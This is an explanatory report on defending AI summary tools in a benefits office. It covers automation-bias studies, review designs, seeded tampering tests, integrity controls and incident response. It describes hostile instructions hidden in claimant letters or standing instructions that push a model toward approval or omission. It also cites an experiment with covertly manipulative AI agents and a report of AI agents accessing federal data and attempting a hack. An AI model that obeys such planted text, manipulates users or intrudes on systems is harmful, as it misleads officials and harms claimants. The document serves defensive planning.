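Officials may be less likely to reject a recommendation if rejecting it requires a page of written reasons and accepting it takes one click. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. The office could ask for the same short explanation, citing a page in the file, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation.

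### What happens when professionals get wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An official who believes the false six-hour limit makes the first mistake, and one who never learns of a letter the summary left out makes the second. Experiments test for the second mistake less often.

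*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food assistance, so their work is close to that of a benefits office. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many of the 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

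On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who received no suggestions were right 38 percent of the time. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Only four questions were easy, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that people will follow a wrong suggestion even when they know the right answer.

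The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They followed its suggestions about equally often regardless of its quality. If someone began altering a tool's output, caseworkers like these probably wouldn't lose trust in it and raise an alarm.

These caseworkers had fewer resources than a disability official would. The researchers asked them not to use outside tools, so they couldn't look up a rule they doubted. They also advise applicants rather than decide claims.

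Physicians in another experiment could check an AI's recommendations against ordinary medical references. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes this 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

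Those physicians scored an average of 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger, because the averages also include three cases with unaltered recommendations.

All 44 participants in the trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) calls for special training to help government staff who decide appeals identify the risks of such systems. The trial suggests that agencies shouldn't rely on training alone.

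An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found even larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

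### Experiments that found little automation bias

Other groups resisted wrong advice much better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point ten seconds or less to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could confirm the answer by eye, they switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials. Members of the public of similar age and education did so in 9.0 percent.

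Those rates look low partly because they count all the trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and members of the public had an 18.2 percent chance. Both are still well below the radiologists' error rate. The cadets had studied AI, but the experiment can't show that their training caused their lower rate. They were also better at the task in practice rounds, although the model adjusted for that.

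In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI estimate. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and from a wrong answer to a correct one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

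*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which specialists received notes that a chatbot had prepared. A classification program couldn't reliably tell these specialists' own clinical notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, so the specialists probably weren't just copying the chatbot's notes. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a false note.

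Earlier experiments on public-sector decisions, including one with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. An official who trusts algorithms and experts equally would show no automation bias by this measure, but could still follow an altered prediction.

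One of those experiments found that people were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful. The first result is still a concern, because someone who alters an output can choose a change that fits what officials already believe about a claimant.

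### Why the results differ

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing their usual kind of work. This difference in participants explains some of the disagreement, but the Los Angeles caseworkers and the physicians in Pakistan were professionals working in their own field, and wrong advice still made both groups' decisions worse.

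Ease of checking probably matters as much. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide in front of them, while the caseworkers had only their memory of complicated rules. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as it becomes harder to verify. A disability official with one page to check against one form is more like the cadets, while an official with a summary of 25 documents and no page references is closer to the caseworkers.

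The cadets and the pathology experts also had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, so any change of mind was deliberate. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the AI's suggestion while making their ratings.

Errors are also more frequent in most experiments than at work, which probably makes people look more alert than they would be on the job. In the physicians' trial, half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong. If the disability office had 40 officials who each decided 1,000 claims a year, and someone altered 40 of that year's summaries, each official would see about one altered summary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials may therefore be less likely to notice an altered summary if the office's tool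 usually works well.

### Errors that someone has chosen

Most of this research is about honest mistakes, or errors that researchers planted to imitate them. A tamperer can choose an error that is hard to notice. Changing two hours to 26 would be obvious, so the tamperer writes six, and may also remove the sentence about the therapist's letter that conflicts with the new figure.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict, after talking with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of influencing the person, and the third had the same kind of aim plus established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents swayed people significantly, and the tactics added little. This suggests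 that a hostile instruction hidden in a letter to an office wouldn't need to include sophisticated persuasion tactics to sway an official, if the model followed it.

But those participants were in a conversation about their own choices and had no file of evidence to consult. Apparently nobody has published an experiment in which benefits officials, with the full claim file and normal deadlines, receive summaries to which an adversary has made plausible changes, so we can't estimate from existing studies how often the disability office would catch tampering. Those studies also mostly score the final answer, so they don't show whether people who rejected the advice would have reported it. If an official assumes the tool made a mistake and corrects the claim without reporting it, that claimant is protected but the security staff still don't know about the intruder.

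### Ways to organize the review

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research which found that requiring people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This requirement may not improve decisions overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped clinicians whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

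Under the full design, the official would read all 25 documents first, which would lose most of the time the tool saves. A shorter version covers only the one or two facts that usually decide a claim. The official opens the physician's form, enters the standing limit, and only then sees the summary. This would expose the change from two to six, but not a change to a fact the official didn't enter.

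#### Showing the source beside each statement

The office could instead show the original line beside each important statement in the summary, so the official can judge whether that line supports the conclusion. The evidence for this design is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word citations and are testing whether they improve caseworkers' accuracy.

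The passage has to come straight from the document store. If it passes through the same connecting software as the summary, an intruder who controls that software can change both to "6 hours". Neither this design nor the software check on quotations can reveal a document that the summary left out.

#### Explanations

A written explanation from the model is a poor substitute for the source. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI, the best result of any format.

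Step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting bad advice, though. Someone who alters a recommendation can alter the explanation to match. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 percent of the time. They followed a bare diagnosis with a wrong explanation or almost none 30.6 percent of the time. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80 percent of the time. At least part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80 percent when it reasoned this way and 75 percent when it gave a bare diagnosis.

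#### Warnings

A warning about a particular case seems more promising than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the AI recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the effect of the traffic light alone is unknown.

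In the disability office, three other models that read the original documents would probably flag a summary that someone had changed from two hours to six. If someone had altered the stored form instead, all three would read "6 hours" and the light would be green. The official could then be more confident in a false fact than with no warning system. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier research that general warnings work, and caution that such warnings may also reduce trust in correct suggestions.

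#### A second reviewer

A second person helps only if that person works from the documents. Two officials who read the same altered summary will usually make the same mistake. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading of radiology reports as slow and expensive, and notes that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 percent of subtle but important errors. If a full reading of 25 documents took 45 minutes, a second reading for every claim would take the office 30,000 hours a year, or 15 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each.

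#### Routing claims by stakes

The office could reserve careful review for claims where a wrong decision would do the most harm. Gosciak and colleagues suggest perhaps not using a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions.

The rule for choosing which claims get a full review must not depend on the AI's output. If only recommended denials got a full review, someone seeking a false approval could avoid it by changing the recommendation to "allow". The office should choose claims using facts that the AI tool can't change, such as the size of the benefit or whether the claimant would lose health coverage, and add some at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding review.

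### What review would cost the disability office

At 10 extra minutes per claim, checking the sources in all 40,000 claims would take about 6,670 staff hours a year, or a little over three full-time employees. The 10 minutes and the other times in the table are assumptions, which an office should replace with its own measurements. Most of these designs seem to have no published time measurements.

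| Review design | Extra time | Hours a year | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check sources in every claim | 10 minutes | 6,670 | Changes already in the sources |
| Record the deciding fact before seeing the summary | 4 minutes | 2,670 | Changes to other facts |
| Show sources beside the deciding facts | 2 minutes | 1,330 | Omitted documents and changes to other facts |
| Check sources where a traffic light is red, in 10 percent of claims | 10 minutes | 670 | Changes that the other models also miss |
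| Check sources in the 20 percent of claims with the highest stakes | 10 minutes | 1,330 | Most changes to the other 80 percent |
| Second full reading of 5 percent of claims | 45 minutes | 1,500 | Nearly all changes to a single claim |

Partial review works much better against widespread tampering than against a change to one claim. Suppose an official who checks a summary against its sources has a 50 percent chance of noticing an alteration. If only one summary is altered, the office has a 50 percent chance of catching it by checking every claim, but a 10 percent chance by checking 20 percent of claims chosen at random. If faulty or hostile software alters 16 of the day's 160 summaries, checking 20 percent gives about an 81 percent chance of catching at least one on the first day. The office benefits only if the official who catches it reports it and somebody checks the other 15.

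Whether 10 minutes is too long depends on how much time the tool saves. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafted follow-up questions for eight people who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. All eight called it useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily have been chance, and reviewers found no significant improvement in their questions. On complex claims, editing the drafts took as long as the writing time they saved.

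Summarizing 25 documents could save far more time than drafting questions does. If the disability tool saves 30 minutes per claim, a 10-minute source check would take up a third of that time, but if it saves only eight minutes, officials who do the check would be faster without the tool.

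## Testing the controls and responding to tampering

Someone has to test the disability office's hash checks, filters and reviewers to find out whether they would stop a tampered summary, because the office's security plan can't show that. Federal agencies have a standard method for assessing controls, but an office can follow it without learning whether an altered document would get through.

### How an assessor judges a control

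NIST (2022) sets out the method in Special Publication 800-53A, the companion to its control catalog. The method breaks each control into short statements for an assessor to judge. According to *800-53a*, an unofficial set of notes on the publication, the assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" after examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, or testing the control. For SI-7, the control on information integrity, the work might look like this:

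| Method | What the assessor does | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the security plan to see whether SI-7 covers the search index | Whether the software follows the plan |
| Interview | Asks the administrator what happened after the last failed check | Whether the answer is right |
| Test | Changes one digit in a test document and watches whether the tool refuses it | Failures under other conditions |

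The assessor usually doesn't have to apply every method to every item, so an office could pass an assessment based only on documents and interviews. At the basic level of coverage, NIST asks only for a representative sample of items. ATO Pathways' *SI-7* shows that the agency also chooses what SI-7 requires after a failed check. If the chosen action is only to log the failure, the office could pass even though its tool goes on to summarize the altered document. For controls against tampering, the office should insist on a test and count a failure that is logged but ignored as a miss.

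An agency can have a written control and still fail to apply it, as happened at the Treasury bureau that runs federal payment systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that the bureau had fully implemented 5 of 14 selected controls over access by Treasury's DOGE team. Treasury policy required users to sign the bureau's security rules before getting access, but the bureau had no process for checking that they had. Officials gave one employee access without a signature because they assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed.

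The bureau also gave that employee permission to change data in a payment system, when it had meant to give read-only access. Managers had approved the request, but nobody was required to check that the access granted matched the access approved. The bureau corrected the mistake within a day, and GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything.

Six weeks later, Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) reached a milder conclusion about the same bureau. The inspector general found that staff had followed access procedures for 19 of 20 users, though a single exception can let someone alter federal payments. The two reports are compatible, because GAO concentrated on how the bureau handled the DOGE team while the inspector general looked at a wider group.

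A penetration test, in which assessors imitate a particular kind of attacker, can reveal weaknesses that a control-by-control review misses. The testers agree on an objective beforehand. For example, the disability office could ask them to change a standing limit in a summary without anyone noticing before the decision. The result shows how much effort the attack took, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the controls are sound.

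### Planting known changes

In the test suggested earlier, called a seeded test, the office plants known changes and counts how many it catches. The changes must be harmless, cover every point in the data path and stay secret from the staff who might catch them.

| Point | Planted change | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored form | "2 hours" becomes "6 hours" | Hash check before use |
| Extracted text | The same change, with the scan left alone | Conversion record |
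| Search index | The therapist's letter disappears | Comparison with the manifest |
| Policy manual | Last year's signed edition replaces the current one | Version check |
| Standing instructions | A new line tells the model to leave out limits on standing | Hash check |
| Claimant's letter | A sentence asks the model to favor approval | Detector or official |
| Finished summary | "Deny" becomes "allow" | Signature check |
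| Log | One entry disappears | Comparison with the root held outside the office |

Most of this testing can run on a copy of the system with invented claimants. Officials are harder to test that way, because people who know they are being tested tend to look more closely. The office could put invented claims into the live queue and withdraw them before any decision takes effect. Submitting 300 claims at two a day would take 150 working days, or about seven months. If a test involves real claimants, Landau and colleagues advise that those claimants shouldn't end up worse off than under the old system.

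The office should also include unaltered claims to count false alarms. For each planted change, it should record what caught it, how long that took and whether anyone reported it. Afterwards, it must confirm that it has removed every planted change, because a forgotten one could mislead an official.

#### What a perfect score means

Suppose the controls miss a fraction *p* of changes like the planted ones. If the trials are independent, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a perfect score comes from solving:

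(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With no misses in 300 trials, the office can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 1 percent. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this limit approximately. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and three misses raise it to about 2.6 percent.

The limit applies to the mixture of changes in the test. If the office spread the 300 changes evenly over ten points, each point would get only 30, and catching all 30 at one point would still be consistent with a miss rate there of almost 10 percent. The office should run more trials at the points where a miss would do the most harm.

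Repeating the same change also adds little when software does the checking. A working hash comparison will catch all 300 changed digits, but if it skips the search index, it will miss every change there. It makes more sense to test each file type, storage location and account once or twice, and save repeated tests for officials and detectors, whose performance varies from case to case.

Even if the office catches 300 out of 300 planted alterations, that is no evidence about other kinds of alteration. An office that catches every changed digit could still miss a persuasive false letter. An attacker will look for a change the testers didn't think of, so someone who didn't design the controls should devise some of the planted alterations.

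### Re-checking decided claims

The office can also look for real tampering by choosing decided claims at random and having someone decide them again from the original documents. If 1 percent of claims are affected, the chance that *n* random re-checks find none is 0.99ⁿ, so the office needs 299 re-checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Detecting rare tampering takes a far larger sample. Suppose only 20 of the year's 40,000 claims are affected. A sample of *n* claims has a 1 − *n*/40,000 chance of missing any one of them, so the chance of missing all 20 is about (1 − *n*/40,000)²⁰. The office would have to re-check about 5,600 claims to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

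| Affected claims out of 40,000 | Re-checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Staff hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 99 | 74 |
| 400 | 299 | 224 |
| 20 | About 5,600 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 38,000 | 28,500 |

Random re-checks therefore take little effort to find widespread tampering, but they are very unlikely to find a change to one claim. Even if a sample of 299 claims shows no tampering, nearly 400 claims could still be affected.

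These numbers assume that reviewers recognize every affected claim. If they recognize only half, the office needs 598 re-checks instead of 299. Reviewers must also work from the signed copy of the policy manual, because a reviewer who looks up the altered rule will confirm the wrong decision, however many claims the office samples.

The office doesn't need to sample anything software can check completely. Software can compare the hash of every stored document and summary, while people look for false statements and bad reasoning. To find rare, targeted tampering, the office can also review groups of claims that share a suspicious feature, such as a representative with an unusually high approval rate. It should keep these results separate from the random sample's results, because it can't use them to estimate how common tampering is overall.

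### Telling tampering from drift

If the office's approval rate rises, the cause could be tampering or ordinary drift, such as a new form at a clinic, more applicants with serious conditions, or a model update by the vendor.

The size of the rise in the approval rate helps only a little. Suppose the office normally approves 40 percent of its roughly 3,300 claims a month. Chance alone would usually move that rate by up to about 1.7 percentage points in either direction. Tampering that caused 100 false approvals a month would add three points, which should stand out, but 20 false approvals spread over a year would be too few to notice in the monthly rate.

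The office can narrow down the cause by running a fixed set of, say, 200 old claims through the live tool every week, using the current model, instructions and manual. If their summaries change beyond the tool's usual variation, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while results for new claims shift, the cause is probably in the incoming documents.

| Evidence | Points toward drift | Points toward tampering |
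|---|---|---|
| Hashes | The manual, instructions and index match their signed versions | One doesn't match, and no approved change explains it |
| Fixed set of old claims | Summaries stay the same, or change after an announced update | Summaries change without explanation |
| Timing | The shift follows a new form or rule | The shift follows an unusual login or edit |
| Claims affected | Many kinds, from many sources | Mostly claims with one clinic, representative or official in common |

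No single row is conclusive. If a firm submitted hundreds of false letters, every hash would still match and the old claims' summaries would stay the same, so only the pattern of affected claims would reveal the tampering. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7* notes that unauthorized changes can come from errors as well as malicious activity, so a failed hash check doesn't prove bad intent.

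Appeals are another signal. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring the number and nature of challenges to automated decisions, because a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. But people whose claims the office wrongly approved have little reason to appeal, so the appeal rate reveals false denials much better than false approvals. When the evidence is mixed, the office should treat the change as tampering until it knows more, because logs may expire while staff debate the cause.

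### Responding to an altered manual passage

Suppose that under the policy manual, a claimant who can stand for "two hours or less" can't do work that requires standing. On April 6, 2026, someone using a contractor's account changes this to "one hour or less" in the search index's copy. The signed manual is intact, and the SI-7 checks don't cover the index. A reviewer finds the change on July 6, after 62 working days.

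The tool retrieves this passage for 48 claims a day, so the passage has influenced 2,976 claims. If it determined the outcome of one in ten, the office has wrongly denied about 300 people.

#### Stop the tool and preserve the evidence

The office should first stop the tool and have officials decide claims from the original documents. Each day of delay could add about five wrong denials. Stopping the tool only for claims that use this passage would be less disruptive, but the office doesn't yet know what else the intruder changed. If the tool normally saves 30 minutes per claim, the full stop will add about 80 staff hours of work a day.

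That will tempt managers to delay stopping the system, so they should agree in advance on what triggers a stop and who can order one. Landau and colleagues call for an "off-ramp", a way to leave automated decision-making, in every system that affects individuals. NIST's draft AI overlay lists fail-safe procedures and automated responses to integrity violations as possible controls. Officials need to practice the manual process, or they may not be able to carry it out when the system is stopped.

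Before anyone repairs the index, staff should copy it along with the logs, account permissions and records of recent logins. They should hash the copies, store them where the suspected account can't access them, and record who handles them. The contractor should preserve its own logs the same day. If technicians rebuild the index first, they may restore the right rule but destroy the evidence of who changed it.

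#### Find the change and trace the decisions

Staff then compare every passage in the index with the signed manual, because an intruder who changed one passage may have changed others. They also check the standing instructions, the model version and the stored hashes. Earlier copies of the index and the log roots held outside the office can help staff work out when the change happened.

The signed output records show which claims the altered passage reached. The real passage has the hash c92b, and the altered one has 4f0a. A search for 4f0a returns 2,976 claims. Claim 30718 isn't among them, because its summary dates from March 20 and its record lists c92b.

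Without those records, the office would have to review far more claims:

| What the office can establish | Claims to review | Staff hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages the tool used for each claim | 2,976 | 2,232 |
| Only when the index was last correct | 9,920 | 7,440 |
| Neither, with a tool that has run for a year | 40,000 | 30,000 |

#### Reopen the decisions and notify people

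The office can rerun the 2,976 claims with the correct passage and review first those whose recommendation changes. Landau and colleagues argue that a system must be able to reproduce a past decision from the same inputs, which requires careful records of its versions and settings. The rerun should only set the order of review. An official who didn't make the original decision should decide each claim again from the documents. The work would take 40 officials about seven working days each.

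An agency's legal power to reopen a decision depends on the program. Social Security's regulations, for example, generally allow the agency to reopen a disability insurance decision within 12 months for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time for fraud and certain other reasons. Slow detection can therefore make a wrong decision harder to correct. It can also cause claimants to miss their own deadlines. Someone denied in early April with 60 days to appeal would have run out of time before the office found the change, so the office should accept late appeals.

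If the false rule had caused wrong approvals, the office could stop the payments only by following the program's rules on notice and appeal. It should also remember that most of those claimants had done nothing wrong.

Landau and colleagues recommend notices detailed enough for people to understand how the agency reached a decision and what they must present to contest it. The letter here should explain that the tool used a false rule, what the correct rule is, and what the office will do next. It should go to all 2,976 claimants, because the office could be wrong about which decisions the passage affected.

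#### Report the incident

This account covers reporting last, but the deadlines start much earlier in the response. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to notify the federal incident center, which CISA runs. CISA's guidelines have given agencies one hour to do so after their central security team identifies an incident. The act also requires agencies to notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred.

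This incident may not count as major. OMB has automatically treated unauthorized changes to the personal data of 100,000 or more people as major, but the false rule changed nobody's personal data and affected fewer than 3,000 claims. The agency would have to judge the harm under the current version of OMB's broader criteria. The office should also tell its inspector general and require a report from the contractor.

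Before restarting the tool, the office should close the route the intruder used, add the index to the SI-7 checks, and make the same kind of change again to confirm that the checks detect it.

### What audits have found

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the Agriculture Department's 82 operational AI uses had started without an authorization to operate, the formal acceptance of a system's security risk. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors couldn't verify that the list of 82 was complete, because the department relied on the people responsible for each use to report it once a year.

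The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory, as OMB required. But it hadn't implemented the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The inspectors selected eight potentially high-impact uses and found that officials hadn't performed or documented the required reviews. They blamed a process that prioritized adopting AI over securing it. The department agreed with all four recommendations and planned to carry them out by December 31, 2026.

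Other watchdogs have found similar management gaps. The tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks its data-quality checks for high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). MeriTalk reports that the Energy Department lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general raised concerns about AI's risks to patient safety. According to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the department replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions. Relying on staff in this way is reassuring only if they can tell when the tool is wrong.

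None of these findings appears to come from a test in which auditors altered data to see whether anyone noticed. They show that some agencies lack the groundwork for protecting AI data, but not how often tampering would succeed.

### Whether tampering has already happened

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which someone altered the inputs or outputs of an AI system to mislead a federal official, though some recent incidents come close. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes AI agents that reached data at two federal agencies and tried to break into a third agency's site. Although access alone isn't tampering, an intruder who can reach a system may also be able to change it.

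Robles (2026) reports in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* that an appeals board found a contractor may have submitted AI-falsified documents in a federal payment dispute. Hash checks can't catch documents that were already false when submitted.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no tampering has happened. After successful tampering, the summary an official reads looks ordinary, and an agency that doesn't check its data has nothing to report. Logs can also be missing. At the Treasury bureau, one DOGE employee saw payment data by asking staff to open the systems for him. GAO found that the bureau couldn't list everything he had seen, because the logs didn't link that access to him.

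Outside auditors may not get the evidence they need either. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that two of the six agencies in GAO's later audit of DOGE access didn't engage. DiMolfetta (2026) adds in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

Some audits stay largely secret for security reasons. DOJ OIG (2026) found weaknesses in 4 of 10 areas of the FBI's information security but published only a summary. Audits of the same office can also be years apart. The inspector general's last audit of security at the Justice Department's National Security Division before the latest review was for fiscal 2020 (DOJ OIG, 2026).

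If each tampering incident had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, ten incidents could occur with about a 60 percent chance that the public would hear of none. The 5 percent is only an assumption, and the public would also hear of no incidents if nobody had tampered with anything.
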